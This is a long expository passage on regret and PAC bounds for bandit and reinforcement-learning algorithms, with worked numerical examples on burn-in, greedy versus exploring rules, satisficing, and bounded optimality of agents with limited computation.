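Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that logarithmic regret is the best one can hope for. Their theorem covers every policy whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T in every bandit of the class. (Without this condition, "always pull A" would be a counterexample, since it has zero regret here and linear regret in the mirror image.) As T goes to infinity, such a policy must pull B at least about ln T / D times, where D measures how much evidence each pull of B gives that its rate is 0.4 and not 0.5:

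D = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.0201.

That makes about 50 ln T pulls, or a regret of about 5 ln T, which is a sixteenth of UCB1's bound. But this minimum holds only in the limit as T grows, and doesn't apply at any particular T.

Auer and colleagues also give a more complicated rule, UCB2, with a tuning parameter that can bring the leading term of its bound arbitrarily close to 5 ln T in this example. Lowering the leading term this way makes the fixed term grow without limit. Over a short run, UCB2 may therefore have a worse guarantee than the simpler rule, despite its better long-run rate.

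All these bounds depend on the gap Δ, which the agent's user usually does not know. Over T steps, regret is at most the smaller of ΔT and roughly 8 ln T / Δ. It is small when the gap is tiny, because each wrong pull loses little, and when the gap is large, because the agent soon detects it. The bound is largest in between, at Δ = √(8 ln T / T), where both expressions equal √(8T ln T). For 10,000 steps, this gap is about 0.086. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives the general version for A machines, a worst-case regret of order √(AT) up to logarithms, and no algorithm can improve on √(AT). With two machines and a gap of about 1/√T, for example, T pulls are too few to tell reliably which is better, and choosing the worse one throughout gives a regret of about √T.

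### Proved bounds and actual performance

An algorithm with a better regret bound may not perform better. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two algorithms with similar bounds can perform differently because the analysis may be looser for one than for the other.

UCB1-Tuned is an extreme case because the original paper proves no bound for it. It replaces UCB1's bonus with one that depends on how much each machine's payouts have varied and is at most about 35 percent as large. Auer and colleagues tested their rules on seven bandits for 100,000 pulls each, averaging over 100 runs. One bandit had two machines that paid with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, the same gap as between A and B. UCB1-Tuned did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all the experiments. *UCB-min* (2026) still describes it as lacking formal regret guarantees.

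There is reason to be wary of UCB1-Tuned. Balancing the scores as before suggests that it pulls B about 25 ln T times in a typical long run of the running example, which is half the Lai–Robbins minimum. It must therefore have either rare runs with very high regret or a poor rate in some other bandit. An average over 100 runs could easily fail to reveal the first problem, and tests on seven bandits could miss the second.

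Two rules with the same average regret can differ in how much their regret varies between runs. *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Ye and Zhong, 2026) defines a rule's instability as the largest standard deviation, across runs, of the number of times it pulls a machine. Under a condition on regret, the paper proves that worst-case regret times worst-case instability is at least a constant times T^(3/2), where T is the length of a run. With a fixed number of machines, the worst-case pull counts of a rule with regret of order √T must therefore vary by an amount proportional to T, and someone who runs the agent once gets a single draw from that distribution.

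### PAC bounds

A regret bound limits the total loss an agent incurs while learning, whereas a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound concerns only the policy the agent ends up with. A PAC bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy the agent chooses after a stated number of samples falls short of the best one by at most ε.

In the running example, an agent could pull each machine n times and name the one with the better record. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that it names B by e^(−nΔ²/2), which falls below 5 percent at 600 pulls of each machine, though about 135 pulls of each are enough. This PAC guarantee doesn't count the losses during those pulls. If the agent then pulls the machine it named forever, the guarantee still allows a 5 percent chance that it is pulling B. Its expected regret may therefore grow by up to 0.005 per step without end, so a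 PAC guarantee does not imply sublinear regret.

A regret bound implies a PAC guarantee. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* explains the conversion for episodic problems, which randomly selects one of the policies the agent used during its run. The expected shortfall of that policy is the agent's average regret, and Markov's inequality then limits the chance of a large shortfall. The conversion can require many more steps than a direct method. UCB1's bound allows about 800 ln T pulls of B in T steps, so it takes about 195,000 steps to guarantee that a randomly chosen pull has less than a 5 percent chance of being B, compared with 1,200 pulls for the direct method.

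### Episodic MDPs

Most algorithms with good bounds for MDPs extend the idea behind UCB1. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from its experience, adds a bonus to state-action pairs it has rarely tried, and follows the policy that looks best under these optimistic estimates.

In *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study MDPs with S states and A actions, whose transition probabilities are the same at every step and whose total reward per episode is at most 1. For K episodes, they prove a regret bound of order √(SAK) + S⁸A³, up to factors logarithmic in S, A and K. The bound does not depend on the episode length H. Its leading term matches a lower bound that already holds for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a state and makes a single choice that does not affect later states. For large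 enough K, planning over a long episode therefore increases worst-case regret by at most logarithmic factors.

An earlier bound has terms √(SAK) and S²A, with factors that grow with log H. The newer one is better in the limit, but a small MDP with 10 states and 4 actions shows the cost. Ignoring logarithms and constants:

| Bound | Fixed term | No longer vacuous after | Leading term dominates after |
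|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier: √(SAK) + S²A | 400 | about 550 episodes | 4,000 episodes |
| July 2026: √(SAK) + S⁸A³ | 6.4 billion | about 6.4 billion episodes | about 10¹⁸ episodes |

At one episode per second, 10¹⁸ episodes would take about 32 billion years. The newer bound reduces the leading term only modestly by comparison, since log H is only about 14 even for episodes of a million steps. The advantage is large only when episodes are astronomically long, a case Zhou and colleagues explicitly want to cover.

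These burn-in times are properties of the proofs and do not imply that the newer algorithm performs badly for 10¹⁸ episodes. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether one can reduce or remove the fixed term. A proof that the term must grow faster than S × A would show that MDPs are harder than contextual bandits over finite runs, even though the two are equally hard in the limit.

Two other algorithms show how a small change in design can shorten a proved burn-in. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* analyzes them in a setting where transition probabilities can differ from step to step within an episode. UCB-VI updates its model after every episode. With 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of 20 steps, the leading term of its bound dominates after about 32 million episodes, again ignoring logarithms. A variant called MVP updates its model only when the number of visits to some combination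 of state, action and step reaches a power of two. The proof then has far fewer possible sequences of updates to cover, and MVP's bound has no burn-in beyond logarithmic factors. For the same MDP, the bound stops being vacuous at about 800 episodes. Nobody has shown that UCB-VI is worse than MVP, and the monograph says UCB-VI's large burn-in may be an artifact of the proof.

Ignoring logarithms leaves out a large factor here. The proof for MVP collects its logarithms and constants in that factor, which starts with 40,000 times the cube of log₂ K. With the factor restored and a failure probability of 5 percent, the bound for this MDP remains vacuous for more than 10¹⁵ episodes. Authors choose such constants to keep a proof short, so the figure does not estimate how long MVP takes to learn. But the theorem as proved gives no useful guarantee for a run of realistic length.

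### Learning without resets

Burn-in is often longer when the environment never resets. The bounds then depend on the span, which is how much more total reward the agent can collect from the best starting state than from the worst. Zamir and colleagues compare their algorithm with the only earlier one that was both computationally efficient and optimal in the leading term of its regret bound. The earlier algorithm's proved burn-in is span¹⁰ × S⁴⁰ × A²⁰ steps, which is about 10⁵⁹ with 10 states (S), 4 actions (A) and a span of 5. Theirs is span² × S³ × A, or 100,000 steps in the same case, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

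Some burn-in is unavoidable. The diameter D of an MDP is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the fastest route. Zamir and colleagues show that with S states and A actions, regret after T steps is at least T/4 in the worst case, for all T up to DSA/32. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 100, this bound covers the first 31,250 steps. Regret can be this high because a reward may depend on a single pair of state and action, and checking each candidate can require a long trip.

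Theorists can drop the assumption of recovery by changing the benchmark. A measure called γ-regret compares the agent's reward at each step with the best discounted value available from its current state. Sublinear bounds then hold even in MDPs with traps, because a trapped agent is compared only with the best it can do from inside the trap. An agent in hell counts as asymptotically optimal for the same reason.

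### Patient Bayesian learners

The bounds so far are for algorithms built around a bonus. A Bayes-optimal agent has no such bonus and can settle for an inferior machine, as in the bandit with 1,001 arms. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (November 2026), Fudenberg and He proved that this loss disappears as the agent becomes more patient. They study a generalization of bandits in which each action reveals draws from one or more unknown distributions, with finitely many actions, distributions and outcomes. As the discount factor goes to 1, the agent's worst-case normalized discounted regret over all possible true distributions goes to zero.

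This is also a limit theorem, but the limit is taken as the agent becomes more patient. At each level of patience, regret counts from the agent's first action, so it includes the reward lost while exploring. An agent that idled through most of its effective horizon would not meet the guarantee.

The theorem requires, roughly, that the prior differ by no more than a constant factor from one that treats the unknown distributions as independent, with a standard form of density for each. Giving every possibility some weight is not enough. In an example from Fudenberg and He, one machine always pays 0.5 and another always pays 1. The agent's prior puts 90 percent of its weight on the hypothesis that the first always pays 0.5 and the second always pays 0, and spreads the rest over all possibilities. However patient it is, the agent pulls the first machine forever. Any payout other than 0.5 from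 that machine would refute the pessimistic hypothesis without the agent having to try the second machine, so waiting for such a payout always looks better, even though it never comes.

The theorem also allows an evaluator to discount differently from the agent, as long as the evaluator's horizon, defined as 1/(1 − discount factor), is at least some fixed fraction of the agent's. The result can fail for much shorter evaluation horizons. In one of the paper's examples, a seller charges 0.5 for a product that never works, and a buyer who starts with a uniform prior over its success rate learns about it only by buying. After any given number of failures, a sufficiently patient buyer still thinks one more try is worth the price. Over a horizon that is short compared with the buyer's, the buyer only loses 0.5 per round.

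For regret averaged over the agent's own beliefs, the proof compares the agent with one that tries every action a fixed number of times and then commits to the best. The loss per period is at most a constant times the cube root of 1 − β, where the discount factor β measures the agent's patience, so making the horizon a thousand times longer divides the bound by ten. For the worst case over the true distributions, Fudenberg and He prove convergence but give no sharp rate.

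## When a simpler method does better over a short run

An agent that explores loses some reward in every run. A greedy agent, which always picks the option with the best record so far, loses heavily only in the runs where it settles on the wrong option. Over a short run, these rare heavy losses can be smaller on average than the losses from constant exploration. If the run is long enough, this reverses, because an agent that has settled on the wrong option loses reward at every later step.

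### A worked crossover

Suppose a bandit has two machines, A and B, that pay with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose also that a greedy rule incurs a fixed regret of 2 before it settles on a machine, and that it settles on B in 5 percent of runs. Playing B adds 0.1 to expected regret per step, so the greedy rule's expected regret after T steps is 0.005T + 2. We compare it with an exploring rule whose regret is 5 ln T, the Lai–Robbins rate.

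| Steps | Greedy rule | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 35 |
| 8,700 | 45 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 502 | 58 |

If the explorer's loss is 5 ln T, the greedy rule is ahead until roughly 8,700 steps. Its lead is largest at 1,000 steps, although the formula exaggerates it there. For the first 280 steps or so, 5 ln T is more than any agent can lose, and at 1,000 steps it is still above UCB1's estimated loss of 25. Over longer runs, the formula underestimates UCB1's loss. The estimate used for UCB1 at 1,000 steps implies that the greedy rule stays ahead of UCB1 until about 23,000 steps.

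Individual runs also differ widely from the average. At 8,700 steps, 95 runs in 100 have lost almost nothing, and the other five have lost about 870 each. Someone who runs the agent only once may reasonably prefer the explorer well before the crossover to avoid the risk of a large loss.

### Tuning a greedy rule to the length of the run

A purely greedy agent settles on B much more often than 5 percent of the time. If A fails on its first pull and B pays on its first, the agent never tries A again, because A's average is 0 and B's always stays above 0. This happens in 20 percent of runs. If both machines fail on their first pulls, the agent picks between them at random until one pays, then stays with that one forever. These two cases alone make B the final choice in a third of runs.

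Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study a remedy that leaves the rule greedy but changes the score it uses. The agent pulls each machine once, and from then on pulls the one with the highest value of

score = (successes + α) / (pulls + β).

The constants α and β act like imaginary successes and pulls. With α = 3 and β = 0, a machine that fails on its first two pulls still has a score of 1.5, so the agent gives it more chances. The effect fades as real pulls accumulate. Adding these constants is called regularization, and setting both to zero gives the pure greedy rule.

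With probability 1, such a rule eventually pulls a single machine forever. Its regret therefore has two parts, and regularization affects them in opposite ways.

The transient part is what the agent loses before it drops B for good. With β = 0, B's score after n pulls is about 0.4 + α/n. If A's score is near 0.5, B stays in contention until α/n has fallen to 0.1, which takes 10α pulls at a cost of 0.1 each. The transient part is therefore about α. (If β is positive, α − 0.5β takes the place of α.)

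The linear part is 0.1T times the probability that the agent settles on B. A machine's score stays frozen while the agent pulls the other one, so the agent settles on the machine whose score would have the higher minimum if both were pulled indefinitely. That machine is B only if A has an unlucky streak, and a larger α makes A's score less sensitive to such streaks. To leading order, the paper's formula gives a probability of ½e^(−0.8α) for settling on B in this bandit. Each extra unit of α adds 1 to the transient part and cuts the linear part by 55 percent. An error rate of 5 percent requires α = 2.9, so the fixed loss of 2 in the worked example was slightly too low.

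The sum of the two parts, α + 0.05T e^(−0.8α), is smallest at α = 1.25 ln(0.04T). For runs of up to 25 steps, the best choice is no regularization at all. For longer runs, the right amount grows with the logarithm of the horizon, here the length of the run. These are the expected losses of three rules, each tuned to a different horizon:

| Rule tuned for | α | Loss after 1,000 steps | After 10,000 | After 1 million |
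|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 4.6 | 5.9 | 17 | 1,255 |
| 10,000 steps | 7.5 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 132 |
| 1 million steps | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 14.5 |

The rule tuned for 1,000 steps settles on B in one run out of 80. On average, it loses less than the explorer, which loses 5 ln T over T steps, until about 39,000 steps. After a million steps, it has lost about 18 times as much as the explorer.

The losses on the diagonal of the table grow like 1.25 ln T, a quarter of the Lai–Robbins rate. The theorem does not rule this out, because whoever tuned these rules knew the two success rates, but not which machine had which. If the machines' success rates were closer, the same α would lead to the wrong choice much more often.

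The formulas are also approximations that become exact only as regularization gets stronger, so the true losses at small α are probably somewhat higher. Zhou, Li and Wang compared their bounds with simulations of 5,000 pulls and found a close match, with the simulated regret slightly above the upper bound in a few cases. In those simulations, the regret of a well-regularized rule grows linearly, but so slowly that it looks flat over 5,000 pulls, and an observer could easily mistake the rule for one that has learned everything it needs.

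### How the tuned rules perform

In practice nobody knows the success rates beforehand. Zhou, Li and Wang therefore built a version called Horizon-Aware, which knows only the length of the run. It estimates the rates from its own results and recomputes α and β whenever the pull count of its most-used machine has doubled. They tested it against 13 established rules on randomly generated bandits with two or five machines, for 600 to 1,600 pulls per machine. For each setting they used 100 bandits and repeated each run 5,000 times. This is the average regret with two machines whose success rates are spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.99:

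| Rule | 1,200 pulls | 3,200 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Aware | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Information-directed sampling | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| UCB1 | 21.4 | 32.6 |
| Pure greedy | 42.5 | 112 |

The greedy Horizon-Aware rule had the lowest regret in all 24 settings, on average 13.5 percent lower than the best rival's. The best rival in each setting was either information-directed sampling, which weighs the expected loss from a pull against the information the pull should yield, or a rule based on optimistic Gittins indices. Both are slow. Information-directed sampling needed 6,211 seconds per bandit over 1,200 pulls, while Horizon-Aware needed 2.8. Thompson sampling, Horizon-Aware's most popular competitor, was faster still at 2.0 seconds.

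The differences among the top policies are small. The best policy collects about 800 in reward over 1,200 pulls, and Horizon-Aware collects about 2 more than Thompson sampling. The gap between the tuned greedy rule and the pure one is much larger. The pure rule came last in this setting, which shows that with so few machines, a greedy rule without regularization performs poorly even over a short run.

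None of these tests shows a reversal, which is a risk for a rule that stays tuned for one horizon while its run continues past it. With two machines, Horizon-Aware's lead over the best rival grew with the length of the run, because the rule retunes itself for each horizon. The longest runs had 8,000 pulls. The two-part bound is for fixed α and β, so it does not cover a rule that keeps changing them. A second version, which is not given the horizon and assumes one that grows during the run, did almost as well, with regret 10.2 percent below the best rival's on average.

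### Many options and little time

Pure greed does much better when there are many options. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) explains why. The greedy agent leaves a machine that pays poorly, and if many machines are nearly as good as the best, one of them is likely to keep paying well. Meanwhile, UCB1 is still trying the others for the first time. In the paper's regret bound, the term for the risk that every good machine happens to pay poorly is T × e^(−Nε²/2), where N is the number of machines within ε of the best. At ε = 0.2, the exponential factor is 0.37 for 50 such machines and 0.00005 for 500.

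*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) calls this "free exploration". It proves that the greedy algorithm's regret is sublinear, though not optimal, when there are enough machines.

How long the advantage lasts depends on what information the competing method is given. Jedor and colleagues consider a continuous range of options, such as prices, where similar options have similar payoffs. Over T steps, their proved bound for a greedy rule grows like T^0.8, while the bound for an exploring rule called MOSS grows like T^0.67. The greedy bound has smaller constants, so it is better up to about 12,000 steps. If neither rule is told in advance how smoothly payoffs vary, the comparison is with a different exploring rule, and the greedy bound remains better for about 10⁴⁶ steps. These figures show where the proved bounds cross, and the rules'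 actual performance may cross much earlier or later.

### Small models with little data

The same tradeoff appears when there are too many states for an agent to learn about each one separately. The agent then has to generalize by estimating values with a model, and the designer has to decide how flexible to make it. A flexible model has more to learn from the same data, but a rigid one makes errors that no amount of data will remove.

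Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, makes this precise for agents whose value estimates are weighted sums of d features. The analysis builds on a 2020 result of Zanette and colleagues, who proved that the best achievable worst-case regret over K episodes is of order

d√K + √d × I × K,

leaving out logarithms and a factor for episode length. The number I is the inherent Bellman error, which measures how badly the features can represent a one-step update of the value estimates. As with the greedy rule, one term levels off relative to K and the other is linear.

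Korkmaz's theorem compares a model with many features and a small error with one that has fewer features and a larger error. With one choice of the theorem's parameters, the large model has 100 features and the small one has 32. Their regrets are then

small model: 32√K + 0.1K
large model: 100√K + 0.01K

After 40,000 episodes, the small model has a regret of about 10,000 and the large one about 20,000. Their regrets are equal at roughly 580,000 episodes. After 100 million, the small model's regret is about 10 million and the large one's about 2 million.

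The theorem compares the two kinds of model in the worst case, each in the environments that are hardest for it, so it does not show that a smaller model does better in any particular environment. It also covers only linear models, so finding out whether anything similar happens with neural networks requires experiments.

Korkmaz looked for the effect in Atari video games, the standard test for this kind of agent. Researchers use two run lengths for these games. The older is 200 million frames. The newer, Atari 100K, allows 100,000 interactions. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) equates this to 400,000 frames, since the game repeats each action for several frames. That is less than two hours of play and 1/500 the length of the older run.

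The agents are all based on DQN, a neural network that estimates the future score from each action. The dueling network splits this estimate into two parts, one for how good the situation is and one for how much each action matters. C51, QR-DQN and IQN estimate the whole probability distribution of future scores, not just the average. In the scores below, 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is a human player. The short-run scores are Korkmaz's. The long-run scores come from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) for the dueling network and from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) for the rest.

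| Agent | Median, 100,000 interactions | Median, 200 million frames | Mean, 100,000 interactions | Mean, 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 23.0% | 152% | 29.2% | 373% |
| C51 | 9.4% | 178% | 31.1% | 701% |
| QR-DQN | 8.2% | 193% | 21.7% | 864% |
| IQN | 5.3% | 218% | 20.5% | 1,019% |
| DQN | 4.8% | 79% | 15.4% | 228% |

By the median, the first four agents rank in the opposite order after the long run from their order after the short one. Korkmaz argues that many researchers had overlooked this possibility. They compared new methods for Atari 100K with descendants of C51, assuming that the best agents over the long run would also be the best over the short run, and left out the dueling network. For example, DrQ, a data-augmentation method built on the dueling network, had a reported lead of 82 percent over one such descendant, but its lead over the dueling network itself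 was only 11 percent.

The reversal is less clear than the medians suggest. On the mean, C51 and the dueling network are about level in the short run. DQN, the simplest agent, comes last on every measure, so simplicity alone does not explain which agent does best. The short runs covered 26 games and the long ones 57. Korkmaz also gave every agent in the short runs the settings from the DrQ paper, which may have favored the dueling network.

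Extra computation can also help when data is scarce, if the agent uses it well. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* names EfficientZero V2, which searches through possible futures before every move, as the best agent on Atari 100K at the time. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), an agent built from an ensemble of learners clearly beat a scaled-up version of BBF, a strong agent, on the same benchmark. An agent seems to do worse in the short run when it has more to learn from the same data, and a larger computing budget does not necessarily give it more to learn.

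### Settling for a good-enough action

An agent can also save time by accepting an option that is good enough when finding the best one would take too long. Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Russo and Van Roy (2018) build it into Thompson sampling in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*.

The paper's simplest example has a very large number of actions, each with a fixed reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. One try reveals an action's reward exactly, but there are too many actions to try them all. Ordinary Thompson sampling does badly here because it picks each action with a probability equal to the chance that the action is the best, and some untried action is almost certainly better than anything found so far. So it keeps trying new actions, with an average reward of 0.5, even after finding one worth 0.99.

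Satisficing Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is the first good-enough one, where good enough means within a tolerance ε of the best possible reward. In this example it simply tries actions in order and stays with the first that is worth at least 1 − ε. The search takes about 1/ε tries, which cost about half a point each. From then on, the agent loses ε/2 per step on average. With a discount factor of γ, the total discounted loss is at most

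1/(2ε) + ε/(2(1 − γ)).

The best tolerance is √(1 − γ), which limits the agent's loss to 1/√(1 − γ), compared with 1/(2(1 − γ)) for ordinary Thompson sampling. At γ = 0.99, the agent should accept anything above 0.9, and it loses at most 10, compared with 50 for Thompson sampling. At γ = 0.9999, the threshold rises to 0.99, and the agent loses at most 100, compared with 5,000 for Thompson sampling.

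Russo and Van Roy attribute the saving to the agent needing less information. Identifying the best of a million equally promising actions takes about 20 bits, and this rises with the number of actions. Identifying the first action within 0.1 of the best possible reward takes about 4.7 bits, however many actions there are.

The idea also works in less artificial cases. One simulation has 400 advertisements that share some known features, and the agent can show only 50. Satisficing Thompson sampling averaged a reward of 1.21 per showing, and ordinary Thompson sampling averaged 0.67. Satisficing while ignoring the shared features averaged 0.79, so most of the gain required both satisficing and using those features. When rewards are noisy, the loss relative to the good-enough level depends on the fraction of actions that are good enough, and the approach helps little if that fraction is tiny.

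A satisficing agent loses a little reward at every step, so if the best action can be found, it eventually falls behind an agent that finds it. Suppose there are 250 actions, again without noise. An agent that tries each action once and keeps the best loses about 124 in reward during its search and nothing afterward. An agent that settles on the first action worth at least 0.95 loses only about 10 during its search but about 0.021 per step afterward, so it stays ahead for about 5,400 steps. With infinitely many actions, the satisficing agent stays ahead of ordinary Thompson sampling indefinitely, because Thompson sampling never stops searching.

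One way to avoid the reversal in the scores is to count only the reward lost below the good-enough level. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, a 2024 paper, gives an algorithm whose expected loss by this measure stays below a constant for runs of any length, as long as at least one option meets the level. How reassuring that is depends on who set the level and why. In the bandit with machines A and B, an agent that pulls B forever would have zero loss if the level were 0.35.

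## What "optimal" means for an agent with limited computation

A satisficing agent needs a threshold. In Russo and Van Roy's example, the researchers calculated the best one for the agent. An agent that had to calculate it itself would have used time it could have spent acting.

Simon proposed satisficing because real people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate. Russell and Subramanian (1995) note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that researchers calculated the best threshold, or "aspiration level", for certain problems, but that this work produced no general theory of how a limited agent should choose.

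### Deciding how long to think

I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent maximizes expected utility after subtracting the utility it loses by spending time on deliberation. A chess program with a minute per move would then examine whichever lines of play lead it to the best move within that minute. To know which lines those are, it has to reason about what each line would reveal, which takes time from the same minute. It could also reason about how much time to spend on that reasoning, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best computations is often harder than choosing the move.

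They escape the regress by optimizing the program instead of the single decision. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would score higher on average in a given set of environments:

best program = argmax of V(l, M, E) over all programs l that machine M can run

Here E is the set of environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected score, including whatever the program loses by being slow. For chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits. Most of these programs do not play chess, but at least one has the best expected result in tournaments played with a clock. So a bounded-optimal program always exists, unlike a perfect player that moves instantly.

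This definition applies unchanged to short runs. If the score covers 1,000 steps, the bounded-optimal program is the one that scores best over 1,000 steps, though on a very small machine even that program may perform badly. Someone also has to find the program. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) observes that the definition moves the problem from the agent to its designer, and that designing such agents is hard in general. The designer also has to know the probabilities of the environments.

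### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for one simple kind of task. A machine reads the zip code on a letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. It has three rules for reading zip codes, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are right with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. A program is a sequence of these rules. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer of the most accurate rule that has finished. If none has finished, it scores nothing.

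If the next letter always arrives after exactly 10 seconds, the best program is the 7-second rule, with an expected score of 0.7. The task is harder when the arrival time is random, with every moment between 0 and 10 seconds equally likely:

| Program | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.16 |
| 5-second rule | 0.25 |
| 7-second rule | 0.21 |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 0.25 |
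| 2-second rule, then 7-second rule | 0.21 |

For example, the last program has an answer of quality 0.2 between seconds 2 and 9 and one of quality 0.7 in the final second, so it scores 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21. No sequence scores more than 0.25. The most accurate rule is a poor choice here because it finishes in time for only three letters in ten.

In a larger simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single network at the most productive setting, with no extra computing power. The designer finds the sequence once, so the sorting machine doesn't have to search for it.

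The designer also has to learn how accurate each rule is. Russell and Subramanian prove that if every accuracy estimate is within e of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best sequence of those rules by at most 2e. With 1,000 test letters per rule, Hoeffding's inequality puts each estimate within 0.043 of the truth with 95 percent confidence. The bound on the shortfall is then 0.086, almost the whole difference between the best and worst programs in the table. The guarantee is therefore nearly vacuous even for this small task, though the program would probably do much better than the bound.

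### What a constant factor hides

Strict bounded optimality is too demanding for most theorems, so Russell and Subramanian also define an asymptotic version, modeled on the way computer scientists ignore constant factors in running times. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every complexity n above n₀,

V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n).

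V\* is a program's worst score across environments of complexity n, and kM is the machine M running k times faster. The program only has to match other programs when it runs on kM and they run on M.

One program can then serve for every kind of deadline. This "universal" program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best one for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. For the mail sorter, this means doing nothing, running the 2-second rule, running it again, and then running the 7-second rule. Because the limits double, for any deadline t some program in the series has a limit between t and 2t, and all the programs up to and including that one take less than 4t in total. A machine four times faster is therefore enough to finish them by the deadline.

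With the same random arrival times as before, the scores are:

| Machine | Universal program | Best program for these arrival times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Four times faster | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The theorem compares the 0.55 in the bottom row with the 0.25 in the top row. Someone who has only the original machine gets 0.16, which means the universal program sorts about 160 of 1,000 letters correctly, while the best program sorts about 250. If the deadline is always exactly 10 seconds, the universal program sorts 200 correctly and the best program sorts 700, because the universal program does not finish the 7-second rule until second 11.

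This loss never ends, because the machine does not get faster as it sorts more letters, whereas the burn-in of a regret bound ends eventually, even if only after billions of years. The definition also sets no limit on k. Russell and Subramanian mention that a chess program that always finds the right move eventually may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. With k = 10⁵⁰, such a program would meet the average-case version of the definition. They say they would be satisfied with a constant "unless k were enormous".

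### Paying for departures from a default

A different approach penalizes deliberation directly, without modeling the machine. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) starts from a default policy, which is what the agent would do without thinking. The agent maximizes its expected utility minus a penalty for moving away from the default. If the penalty is zero, this reduces to ordinary maximization of expected utility.

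*Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) gives the objective in this form:

maximize (1 − β) × expected utility − β × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chosen probabilities p are from the default probabilities p₀. In bits, it is the sum over all actions of p × log₂(p/p₀). The agent's budget, the largest D it is allowed, determines the weight β. The solution multiplies each action's default probability by 2^(U(1 − β)/β), where U is the action's utility, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

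Machines A and B from the bandit have expected rewards of 0.5 and 0.4. If the default is a coin toss, a budget of 0.1 bits gives β = 0.082, and a budget of 0.5 bits gives β = 0.032.

| Budget | Probability of pulling A | Expected reward | Expected loss over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.45 | 50 |
| 0.1 bits | 68% | 0.468 | 32 |
| 0.5 bits | 89% | 0.489 | 11 |
| 1 bit | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |

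The first tenth of a bit removes more than a third of the loss. But the default matters a great deal. If the agent pulls B nine times in ten by default, a budget of 0.5 bits raises the probability of pulling A to only 42 percent, and always pulling A requires 3.3 bits. The default plays a role similar to a Bayesian agent's prior, and there is no neutral way to choose either.

An agent can behave like this without calculating any costs. According to *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), it can draw options at random from its default policy and accept each one with a probability that depends on the option's utility, which amounts to satisficing with a random threshold. With the coin-toss default and the 0.5-bit budget, it always accepts A, accepts B 12 percent of the time, and needs 1.8 draws on average. With 0.1 bits, it accepts B 46 percent of the time and needs 1.4 draws on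 average. The search stops when resources run out, so the agent doesn't have to decide how long to think. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) adds that only an outside observer would describe such an agent as trading utility against cost.

This ends the regress, but the bits measure how far the agent moves from its default, not how hard it is to know where to move. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which one option gives a certain reward of 0.6 and the other gives a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Starting from a coin toss, choosing correctly takes exactly one bit, the same as choosing A over B. But no realistic computer can find that digit. Drawing options at random doesn't help either, since the agent would have to know the digit to evaluate the bet.

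### When a finite memory has converged

Memory is another limit. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel et al., 2023) defines a bounded agent as one with a finite number of internal states. A fixed rule updates the state after each observation, and the state determines the probabilities of the agent's actions. The state includes everything the agent stores, such as its network weights and memory, so the definition covers practically every agent built so far.

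They then define convergence for such an agent in two ways. The first, which concerns behavior, uses the smallest number of states needed to reproduce everything the agent might do from time t on. This number can never rise as t increases, and the agent's behavior has converged when the number stops falling. For example, an agent that has settled on one slot machine needs only one state from then on.

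The other answer concerns performance. Abel and colleagues define distortion as the largest difference in expected future reward between two visits to the same internal state. Distortion can't rise over time either, and performance has converged when distortion reaches its limit, which can be above zero. For example, if an agent's memory is too small to distinguish a room with rewards from a room without them, its expected future reward will keep differing between visits to the same internal state.

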